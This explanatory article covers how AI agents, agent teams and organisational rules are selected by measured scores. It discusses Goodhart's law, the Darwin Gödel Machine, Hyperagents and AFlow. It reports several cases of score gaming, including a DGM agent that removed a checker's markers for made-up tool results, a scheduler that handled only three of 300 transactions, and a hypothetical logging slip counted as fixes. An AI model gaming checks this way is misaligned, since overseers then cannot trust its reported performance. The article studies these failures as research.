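# Selecting AI agents and organisational designs by measured performance when the measure can be gamed

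## What does it mean to select a design by its score?

Selecting a design by its score means making several versions, scoring them all on the same test, keeping the one that scores best, and repeating the process from that version. Researchers now use this method on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model for jobs such as repairing software. Governments and firms do something similar, more slowly, when they try a rule, count the results, and keep or drop it. The method doesn't require a theory of why one version beats another, but it does require a score that goes up when the design gets better, and a score can also go up for other reasons.

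Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts. It runs commands, edits files, takes in the results and goes on to the next step. Most of what turns a model into an agent sits outside the model. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the prompts, tools, control flow, memory and orchestration code. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses it a little more narrowly, for the code that determines what information to store, retrieve and show to the model. Two agents that share a model can behave quite differently if their harnesses differ. As the AI company Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, its guide to building such tests, a test of an agent is always a test of the harness and model together.

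### One agent and fifty bugs

Suppose a team has a coding agent that repairs bugs. Its model doesn't change. Its harness consists of a page of instructions and three tools, for searching files, editing them and running a program's tests. The team has collected 50 old bugs, each with an automated check that passes only if the bug is gone. The agent tries all 50 and fixes 27.

Those 50 bugs are the selection set, the tasks whose scores decide which version survives. Fifty is a realistic number, since Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures. Early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to show up in a sample that small, though mature agents need bigger and harder sets. The automated check is the evaluator, which turns an agent's output into a score. The evaluator could also be a person, or another model with a grading rubric. Code is fast and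 cheap but can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. Human experts are the standard for judging other evaluators, but they are slow and expensive.

Another AI model, called the proposer, now often writes the new version. It reads the records of the failed attempts, finds that the agent keeps editing the wrong file, and rewrites the instructions and the search tool. The old harness is the incumbent and the rewritten one is a candidate. The candidate tries the same 50 bugs and fixes 30. That is more than the incumbent's 27, so the candidate becomes the new incumbent, and the proposer starts its next rewrite from there. If the candidate had fixed only 26, the team would have discarded it.

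That is a complete selection loop. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the field of "agent evolution" in much the same terms: a proposer writes candidates, and selection accepts those that score higher. The design is whatever the loop varies and selects, which here is the harness. Real systems differ in the details. In *Meta-Harness*, for instance, the proposer can open the source code, scores and execution records of every earlier candidate and start its next rewrite from any of them.

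What the team would like to know about a harness *h* is its quality *Q*(*h*): how often it would succeed, on average, over all the bugs that users will ever bring to it. What the team has is a score *S*(*h*), the share of these 50 bugs that it fixed in this particular run. The rule for replacing *h* with a candidate *h′* is

*S*(*h′*) > *S*(*h*)

and the hope is that

*Q*(*h′*) > *Q*(*h*).

Everything that goes wrong with the method happens between those two lines. Part of the gap comes from the agent, which may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next with nothing changed. Zeng and colleagues write an observed score as the average that endless repetition would give, plus noise that is zero on average. *HarnessFlow* (2026), a system that searches over harnesses, averages repeated runs to reduce this noise in its estimate of each score. But repeated runs on the same 50 bugs can only measure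 how well the harness does on those 50 bugs.

So the team sets some other bugs aside as a held-out set, which consists of tasks that neither the proposer nor the selection rule has used. *HarnessFlow* selects the harness that scores highest on the selection tasks, then reports that harness's score on a separate test set. Ursekar and colleagues give the proposer different amounts of information about three groups of tasks. For the first group, it gets everything, including the inputs, the result of each case and a full record of what the agent did, so that it can diagnose failures. For the second, it gets only an overall score, which is enough to choose between candidates. The third group, the final test tasks, sits behind a separate server that the proposer cannot reach until it has nominated one harness as its entry.

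### Why a test and not a proof

Scoring a change on 50 tasks is a crude way to find out whether it helps. A much stricter standard, in theory, is to require proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes in detail the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a second routine that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for success, such as total expected future reward. The proof searcher works through pairs of possible rewrites and possible proofs, looking for a proof that carrying out the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace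 any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

In the theorem, "leaving the code alone" includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. A proof that rewriting now is better therefore also shows that waiting is not worth it. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the machine's resources and the proof search it began with.

Requiring proof that a change is an improvement is a severe restriction. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove. A machine with a finite budget must also pass over those whose proofs would take too long. The problem is worse for agents built on language models, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a model will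 react to a reworded instruction.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, call such proofs impossible in practice. For example, more tools ought to help a coding agent, but a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent that works in another. Their own system, which creates new agents from an archive of earlier ones, rewrites its code first and then tests the result on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They liken this to biological evolution, where nothing checks a mutation in advance. They acknowledge that this approach assumes a higher benchmark score indicates better coding ability, and with it a better ability to rewrite oneself. The second part of that assumption does not hold automatically. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cautions that repeated optimisation alone does not establish that a system is getting better at improving.

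There are reasons to use tests besides the lack of proofs. Without tests, a team learns that a change did harm when users complain. And where a test is cheap, as Ursekar and colleagues note, trying many candidates can replace thinking hard about any one of them. This works less well for harnesses, because each evaluation means running an unpredictable agent over many tasks, which is expensive.

Proof would not have removed every problem, either. A Gödel machine proves theorems about the utility function somebody gave it. If that function left out something important, the machine would pursue the wrong goal even though every proof was valid. Replacing proofs with tests adds errors from luck and several other sources, but the risk of measuring the wrong thing already existed with proofs.

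### Teams and organisations

The same loop can select designs other than a harness. Suppose the team replaces its single agent with three, one to plan the repair, one to write the code and one to review it. The design is now the division of labour and the rules for who passes what to whom. A candidate might drop the reviewer or add a second programmer. The 50 bugs, the evaluator and the replacement rule can stay the same.

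An example from a human organisation is an employment office that rates its staff by the number of cases they handle. A manager proposes rating them by the number of people they place in jobs instead. The office tries the new rule for a year, placements go up, and the office keeps the rule. The manager is the proposer, the old rule is the incumbent, and the office's own records are the evaluator.

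The American psychologist Donald Campbell wanted governments to work roughly like this. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he urged reformers to stress the seriousness of a problem without promising that their programme would solve it, so that they could try another if the first one failed. Unlike the coding agent, an office cannot run the same year twice, and so much else changes in the meantime that it may be hard to tell whether a new rule did anything. A more important difference for scoring is that the people inside an organisation know about the measure, and their careers may depend on it. Campbell observed that in the United States an evaluation of a programme tends to become an evaluation of the agency and its directors.

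### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two warnings from the 1970s about using measures to guide decisions are easier to apply in their original form than in the slogan that has largely replaced them.

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In 1976 the Reserve Bank of Australia published the papers from a conference on monetary economics held in Sydney in July 1975, including *Problems of Monetary Management* by the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the law in its original form, which is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

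This regularity was the link between the amount of money in an economy and national income. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the money supply. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without giving its origin, each country picked the measure of money with the steadiest record, and the link then broke down most badly for that measure. The account describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line with no deep analysis behind it.

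Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions of their time, not flukes in the data.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hoskin (1996) had already written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both are stronger than Goodhart's own claim, which was that a measure tends to collapse under pressure. Some measures can therefore hold up for a while, or under light pressure, and anyone who selects by score is relying on that.

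Campbell's law appeared in the 1976 paper, a version of which Campbell had presented in Hungary in May 1974. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell counted this as two laws and said they held "at least" for the American scene.

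Campbell reports that employment office staff rushed through interviews when they were rated on cases handled, and that when they were rated on placements, they concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. In the second case, the placement figure no longer measures how well the office serves job seekers, and the service has got worse.

### Gaming without a cheat

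An employment officer who takes only the easy cases presumably knows what is going on. It is tempting to conclude that gaming requires somebody who games. It does not, and for selection loops it is better to define the word without any reference to motive: gaming is raising a score without a matching gain in what the score stands for, whether or not anyone intends it. (Papers on AI often call this reward hacking.)

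In the coding agent example, the incumbent harness fixes 30 bugs. Suppose the scoring script reads its results from a log written by the harness's own test-running tool. While tidying up that tool, the proposer accidentally changes how it logs checks that run out of time. The tool used to record them as failures, but now it leaves no entry, and the script counts a bug with no recorded failure as fixed. The new candidate fixes only 27 bugs, but the checks for four more time out and those bugs count as fixed. It therefore scores 31 and beats the incumbent, despite fixing three fewer bugs.

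The problem gets worse because every later version descends from this one and inherits the slip along with the rest of its lineage, the chain of ancestors behind a design. If a later proposer corrects the mistake and changes nothing else, the score drops back to 27 and the selection rule rejects the correction. The loop has therefore found and preserved a cheat that no one intended.

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures on computers have long known that selection can produce designs that game the score. They score each variant with a formula called a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, describes virtual creatures that were supposed to evolve jumping but instead somersaulted without jumping. The mutations behind the somersault had no motive, and selection kept them because the somersault scored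 well.

Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, show that random noise alone can make selected designs look better than they are. If the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus random noise, picking the designs with the highest *M* favours both high *G* and lucky noise, so the winners' true quality will on average fall short of their scores. A score can also be too low. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 officially failed because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. But a loop that keeps high scorers and discards low ones favours designs whose scores are too high over those whose scores are too low.

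For the coding agent whose score has just gone up, there are five ways in which the new score can exceed what the design is worth:

1. Luck: the agent's results vary from run to run, and the candidate had a good run.
2. Overfitting: the changes suit these particular 50 bugs and do little for any others.
3. Extra computation: the new harness makes five attempts at each bug where the old one made one, and the old one might have done as well with five.
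4. Tampering: a change to how results are produced, scored, recorded or passed on makes them misleading, as the slip in the test-running tool did.
5. A proxy that measures the wrong thing: the checks pass, and the score is accurate as far as it goes, but the repairs are ones that no maintainer of the software would accept.

Running the same 50 bugs another ten times would reveal the effect of luck. The other four would remain, and the team would become more confident in a misleading number.

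## How do archive-based methods decide which agents to keep?

The replacement rule in the bug-fixing example discards any candidate that fixes even one bug fewer than the incumbent. An archive-based method would keep both designs and might build its next variant from the weaker one. It uses one rule for which designs enter the archive and another for which stored design to build on next. Most of the systems below admit almost any design that runs, so selection depends mostly on the second rule.

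### Why keep a weaker design?

*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents game their tests, compares three search strategies that differ in what they keep. Linear search always revises the latest version, even if it was not an improvement. Autoresearch does the same but also keeps track of the best version so far. AIDE keeps a tree of versions and branches from the most promising one. The versions are programs that an agent writes, but anyone who searches over agents must also choose what to keep.

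Suppose the proposer gives the bug-fixing agent a new editing tool that changes single lines, where the old tool overwrote whole files. The instructions still describe the old tool, so the agent keeps misusing the new one, and its score drops from 27 bugs fixed to 24. Rewriting the instructions would now raise the score to 33. A loop that keeps only the best version never reaches 33, because it discards the new tool when the score drops. It is stuck at a local optimum, a design that no single change improves, even though a combination of changes would. Researchers call the version that scored 24 a stepping stone.

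Most weak designs never lead to better ones, and nobody can tell in advance which will. Evolutionary computation has some older methods for choosing which designs to keep. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores the goal and favours designs that behave differently from those already in the archive. Quality-diversity methods look for designs that are both different and good. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. It sorts designs into cells by features chosen beforehand and keeps the best design in each cell. For coding agents, the features might be the cost per bug and the number of tools, so a cheap agent with two tools would compete only against other cheap agents with two tools.

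An archive can also select designs by which tasks they solve. *SpecForge* (2026), a system that refines the specifications given to coding agents, records a separate pass rate for each part of the software. One version dominates another if it does at least as well on every part and better on at least one. The system adds a new version to the archive if no stored version dominates it, and removes any stored versions that the new one dominates. A version that scores 90% on one part and 10% on another can therefore stay in the archive alongside one that scores 60% on both, despite its lower average. To choose what to expand next, the system gives credit to the top version on each part, splits the credit between tied versions, and picks versions with more credit more often.

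### Meta Agent Search

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, one of the first methods to search over an agent's entire program. A language model, the "meta agent", proposes new agents. It usually starts with an archive of known designs, such as one in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering and another in which several copies of the model debate. In each round, the meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea, writes the code for it, and reviews its draft twice to check that the idea is new. The new agent then attempts a set of validation tasks. If it crashes, the meta agent gets up to five tries to fix it. The agent then joins the archive with its score, however low.

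In this method, the meta agent can borrow from anything it has read, so no design has a single parent. Hu and colleagues give an example from ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-4 designed the agents and the weaker GPT-3.5 ran them, with 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for the final test. In the third of 25 rounds, the meta agent designed an agent that produces several answers, refines them, and combines the best. It introduced three more ideas in rounds 5, 11 and 12: feedback from diverse sources, critics that look for specific traits such as simplicity, and simulated human feedback. None of the three scored well at first, but the best agent of the search combined them all.

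This illustrates stepping stones well, but it is an interpretation made after the fact and doesn't show that the search needed its archive. The results looked strong at the time. Hu and colleagues report gains over hand-designed agents of 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on a set of maths problems. The meta agent's own abilities stayed the same throughout the search, although it had a longer archive to read by the time it designed its last agent.

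### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) has the agent rewrite itself. It starts with one coding agent, which has a fixed model and two simple tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration begins by choosing a parent agent from the archive.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score *α*, between 0 and 1, and on *n*, the number of children it has already had that can still edit code. Zhang and colleagues first turn the score into a value *s* with an S-shaped curve:

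*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (*α* − 0.5)))

They then calculate a novelty bonus *b*, which shrinks as the agent has more children:

*b* = 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent's weight is *s* × *b*, and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score drop out, since they have nothing left to improve on the benchmark. Here is the calculation for an archive of three invented agents:

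| Agent | Score *α* | Working children *n* | *s* | *b* | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 35% |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 17% |

Agent A has the best score, but B is the likelier parent because A has already had four children. Even C, which solves only a fifth of the tasks, gets about one turn in six. Without the novelty bonus the chances would be 61%, 33% and 6%. The formula has no way of knowing whether C is a stepping stone. It only makes sure that C gets a turn eventually. (The later Huxley-Gödel Machine judges potential parents by how well their descendants do.)

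After DGM selects a parent, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted repair, and the task's official tests and their results. o1 must then propose one improvement that would help with coding in general and write it as a feature request, which the parent implements in its own code. Because o1 sees the official tests, answers to these tasks could in principle end up written into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this.

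The child starts with 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it moves on to 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues from Python projects, a child that solves over 40% of the first 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to another 140. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a child must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to attempt the next 50. Testing in stages saves money, since running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. It also means that strong agents are scored on more tasks than weak ones, and that a decent agent can fail the first stage through bad luck.

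To enter the archive, the child must compile and still be able to edit code, but it doesn't have to outperform its parent or any other agent. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the agents that DGM generated met this requirement. The requirement tests whether an agent can keep modifying itself, but doesn't check how it got its score. In a side experiment, one agent raised its score by removing the markers that a checker used to detect made-up tool results.

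### What DGM achieved

Over 80 iterations, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The final agents could view a file by line and replace part of the text without overwriting the rest. They could also make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, which costs more to run.

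The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their own parents. A loop that only accepted improvements would have rejected both. To find out how much the archive mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of DGM:

| Version | What it does | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Picks parents from the archive by the formula | 50.0% | 38.0% |
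| Greedy | Always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | Has the original agent make every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The bottom row is the wrong comparison for choosing between an archive and an incumbent, because that version always keeps the latest agent, even if an earlier one was better. A single bad edit therefore damages everything after it. The greedy version is much closer to the ordinary replacement rule, and it trails full DGM by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The Polyglot gap is only four tasks out of 50, but it is well above the variation between repeated runs of full DGM on that benchmark, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The paper gives no such repeats for the greedy version.

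A full DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without an archive and the version without self-improvement each cost roughly $10,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. They may be right, but they did not spend another $12,000 on either cheaper version to check whether it had stalled.

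Some of the improvement carried over to other models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the starting agent scored 19.0%. On o3-mini the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot barely beat the starting agent on other models. It scored 33.3% against 32.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% against 35.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain of about three tasks out of 225 in each case. The paper also counts these small gains as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, which seems generous.

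There is better evidence that the improvements transfer between programming languages. An agent that evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one that evolved on all the languages. The improvements also transferred between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with the starting agent's 14.2%, and the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

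These absolute scores are all out of date. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) adapted DGM's simple starting agent and ran it on a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agent solved 81.7% of 120 SWE-bench tasks before any search had begun. The comparison between DGM's versions is still useful.

### Hyperagents: editing the improver

DGM rewrites its agents, but it always uses the same handwritten prompt to have o1 read a log and choose what to change. DGM also relies on agents getting better at rewriting themselves as their scores improve, which is much less plausible outside coding. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at rewriting its code.

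*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that does the task and the agent that modifies it into one program that can edit all of itself, including its prompts, tools, memory, control flow and the way it decides what to change next. The first version has almost no guidance beyond an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The evaluator, the tasks, the underlying model and the number of iterations stay fixed, and in the main experiments so does the rule for choosing parents. Preventing the program from editing the evaluator is partly a precaution against gaming.

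*Hyperagents* selects parents by DGM's rule, with one useful change. DGM centres its S-shaped curve on a score of 0.5. The curve flattens at high scores, so once every agent does well, they all get similar values. Agents scoring 0.9 and 0.7, for example, get *s* values of 0.98 and 0.88. *Hyperagents* instead centres the curve on the average of the three best scores. If that average is 0.8, the same two agents get 0.73 and 0.27.

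On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as DGM, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. It outperformed the original DGM on two other jobs, each with held-out test tasks and five runs per method. In predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, its median score rose from 0 to 0.710, while the original DGM stayed at 0. In writing reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's performance during training, its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, while DGM again got 0.

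The starting agent scored 0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the climb to 0.710 came from learning to format them correctly. An existing handmade reviewer scored 0.630, which lies inside the new system's confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750. When the researchers rewrote DGM's fixed prompt by hand for the new jobs, DGM scored 0.590 and 0.348, and its remaining differences from the new system were not statistically significant. *Hyperagents* therefore shows that the system can do by itself roughly what a person would otherwise do when moving DGM to a new field, which is useful but less than the raw scores suggest.

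When the system ran without its archive, its medians fell to 0 on paper review and 0.116 on reward design. As with DGM, each new agent replaced the last whether or not it was better, so the result is again little evidence of how well keeping only the best agent would work.

The strongest evidence that the improver itself had improved comes from a transfer test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took programs that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. With the improver held fixed for 50 iterations, the best resulting graders reached a median of 0.630, compared with 0 for the original improver. Transferring only the part that makes changes gave 0.620, and transferring only the part that does the task gave 0.100. The experienced improvers had built tools for tracking scores and a memory of past attempts. One stored note contains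 a problem (the latest paper reviewer had started accepting 94% of papers), a diagnosis (the previous change overcorrected) and a proposed fix (clearer criteria for rejection). However, the starting grader in this test also scored 0 because of its output format, so some of the advantage may come from having met that problem before.

In a longer run of 200 iterations, in which the improver could keep changing, the head start nearly disappeared. Programs with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The paper acknowledges that it has not shown self-accelerating improvement.

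Other researchers have since made the selection rules editable. In Zhou (2026), *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a language model chooses which ancestor to build on and which candidates to store, and it can rewrite the code that guides those choices. The model cannot change the evaluation signals or the division into training and test tasks. The method raised scores by 15 to 39 points in four text-based game environments but brought no improvement in a fifth, which was too hard for the underlying model.

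### Searching without task scores

One way to keep agents from gaming the score is to search for better agents without using it. In SelfSearch, the agent never sees a benchmark task or result during the search. It learns from records of earlier attempts to modify itself, which contain the agent's reasoning, the commands it ran, what happened, and the resulting code changes. The idea is that editing an agent is itself a demanding coding job, so a weakness that shows up there, such as difficulty searching a long file, will also matter when the agent repairs other software.

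Two lineages run in parallel for ten generations. Agents in one are instructed to look for missing abilities, and agents in the other to get better at changing their approach when a plan fails. In each generation, the current agent in each lineage reads the two latest records, edits a copy of itself, and tries out the changes. The copy then becomes the next agent without being compared with its predecessor, so the search involves hardly any selection beyond a check that the new program loads and runs. The system stores every version, but only for evaluation afterwards.

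In one search for better agents, an agent in one of two lineages shortened long search results by keeping only the beginning and end of each line, which could hide a match in the middle. The other lineage found this fault in the records, though it had not shown up in any benchmark, and fixed it by centring the excerpt on the match. The first lineage then reproduced the fault and adopted the fix.

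Yang and colleagues ran the method once with GPT-5.6 models and once with DeepSeek V4 models, and tested the final agents on three benchmarks. The average score of the two lineages beat the starting agent's score in all six combinations of model family and benchmark. With DeepSeek, both lineages rose from 81.7% to 86.7% on SWE-bench tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, one GPT lineage rose from 43.8% to 55.1%, but the other rose only to 44.9%. One DeepSeek lineage got slightly worse on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, which the search could not have detected. The searches cost $6.52 and $4.03.

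These experiments are small. Removing the records of earlier attempts lowered the average SWE-bench score by 2 to 3 points, which is only a few of the 120 tasks. The researchers also did some selecting beforehand, refining the instructions over several pilot searches by reading what the agents did. They did not run the pilot agents on any benchmark, so this tuning could not fit the test tasks directly. Searching without scores removes the pressure to game them, but anyone who wants the best of the resulting agents still has to test them and choose.

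### Is an archive worth its cost?

An archive can supply parents for the next design, and it can also serve as reading material for the proposer. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested how much reading Meta Agent Search should do. In the original version, the meta agent sees every earlier design. In a second version it sees only the seven designs it started with, so it learns nothing from its own work. In a third it sees the seven best designs so far. The table gives averages over four sets of questions and three runs:

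| What the meta agent sees | Best agent, selection questions | Same agent, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier designs | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven initial designs | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

The meta agent did worse when shown all its earlier designs than when shown none of them. El and colleagues don't establish why, though a prompt full of mediocre designs may be a poor guide. They conclude that deriving new designs from the best earlier ones works better than either approach. On the questions used for selection, the five best agents from that method averaged 57.0, against 55.9 when the meta agent saw none of its earlier designs. But showing it none came out slightly ahead on the held-out questions. With three runs and gaps this small, the two methods are about level.

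Basing new agents on the best earlier ones also made the agents more alike in which questions they answered correctly. The agents from the version that didn't use earlier designs could together answer the most questions. The expense of designing agents was hard to justify in any case. Counting that expense, the designed agents gave cheaper correct answers than the best starting agent on only two of the four question sets, and only after about 15,000 questions.

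Studies of program search raise the same doubt. In program search, a language model writes programs to solve a fixed problem, and the archive holds programs instead of agents. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. One simple method asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best one. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense. They also had the methods design agents for competition maths. The resulting designs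 did worse on test questions than a simple majority vote, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer.

Comparing methods by the number of programs or iterations tends to favour archive methods, because each of their proposals uses more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and the usual unit of cost). The prompt includes the program under revision and part of the archive, and both grow during the search. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this over 600 runs in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. One evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while one independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000. At equal tokens, evolution beat independent attempts by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of method and task. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all used the same geometry problem of placing points so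 that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible. On that problem, improving a good program kept producing gains. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while the independent attempts had almost stopped, so a larger budget might favour the archive more.

Two alternatives to an archive are making independent attempts and keeping only the best program so far. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) argue for the second in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, where they sample many edits to that program. In the three areas they tested, they report better results than both evolution and the simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues. This conflicts with the DGM experiment, where always building on the top scorer did clearly worse.

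The difference may depend on what each method searches for. A program for a geometry problem gets the same score every time, so the program with the highest score is the best found so far. An agent's score depends partly on luck, so a greedy search can spend its whole budget on the descendants of an agent that scored well by chance. In DGM, parent agents also write their own successors, and the agent that solves the most tasks may not make the best changes. Both explanations are guesses. None of the agent studies above compares keeping an archive with keeping only the best agent at equal cost. The closest is a side comparison by Yang and colleagues, who gave an archive search and a linear search ten revisions each. The archive search solved five more tasks than the linear search in one of four comparisons and one or two fewer in the other three, but spending was unequal.

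An archive offers little protection when the evaluator has a flaw that programs can exploit. In one task that Oved and colleagues studied, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The top program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them, and the scorer accepted it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs in the archive all used this trick, so a search that favours high-scoring parents would mostly have picked parents that used it.

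## How are teams of AI agents selected?

A selection loop can score a whole team, such as the planner, programmer and reviewer in the bug-fixing example, as one design. The search works much as it does for single agents, but teams are harder to judge because several agents usually cost more to run than one and a group score doesn't show which members were responsible for it.

### What can vary in a team

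*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a member as a model, the instructions that give it a role, and its tools. Changing any of these, or the links between members, changes the team. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) represents a team as a graph whose links show who assigns work, who supervises, who checks and who reports to whom. Work can pass in sequence from design to coding to testing, or go to several agents at once. Using several agents at once gives more varied answers, but it requires more messages and computation, and the results then have to be merged. In the bug-fixing team, for example, two programmers might each attempt the repair and the reviewer might choose between their versions.

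Teams can also differ in how they keep records. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a team's design includes where each member writes its findings and who must read them.

### AFlow: searching over workflows

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, write a team as a program. Each call to a language model has its own prompt, and ordinary code decides what happens to the answer. The proposer can write calls from scratch or use ready-made blocks, such as one that reviews and revises an answer or one that takes a vote among several. The model stays fixed, so the search changes only the prompts and the code:

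1. Set aside a random fifth of the tasks for selection and the rest for the final test. Run a nearly empty workflow five times on the selection tasks and keep those on which its score varies most.
2. Choose a workflow to build on, either one of the best so far or the original.
3. Show the proposer that workflow, its logs, and every earlier change to it with the result. The proposer makes one change, such as adding a review step.
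4. Run the new workflow five times on the selection tasks and take the average.
5. Record whether the change helped, so that the proposer doesn't repeat a failure. Return to step 2, for up to 20 rounds.

This is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs, which spends most of its effort on promising branches. In step 2, a workflow with score *s* gets a weight *w* that depends on its distance from the best score *m*. Its chance of selection *P* combines that weight with an equal share for each of the *n* workflows:

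*w* = exp(0.4 × (*s* − *m*))

*P* = 0.2 / *n* + 0.8 × *w* / (sum of all weights)

If scores are in percentage points, three workflows at 90, 88 and 80 have chances of 61%, 31% and 8%.

In AFlow's search on a set of school maths problems, for example, the proposer added a reviewer in round 5 that overwrote answers without any reasoning of its own, and accuracy fell. The search then went back to an earlier workflow and improved that one instead. Over six benchmarks of maths, coding and reading, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3% on the test tasks. The best hand-designed method, a majority vote over five answers, averaged 76.0%, and a single plain call to the model averaged 72.8%. Meta Agent Search's designs averaged 67.2%, which was worse than the single call.

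Every agent in these workflows was the same model with a different prompt, so AFlow may not have needed a team. Xu and colleagues had one agent play all the parts in a single conversation, adding each role's instructions when its turn came. The single agent averaged 77.7% over the six benchmarks and the team averaged 78.9%. The single agent did slightly worse on four benchmarks, but its estimated cost was about a third lower because a model can reuse its processing of the earlier conversation. AFlow had mostly found good procedures, and it made little difference whether one agent or several carried them out.

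### GPTSwarm: learning which links to keep

Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSwarm*, keep the members fixed and search over the links between them. With 20 possible links there are more than a million possible teams, far too many to test. GPTSwarm therefore gives each link a probability *θ* of being present and adjusts the probabilities:

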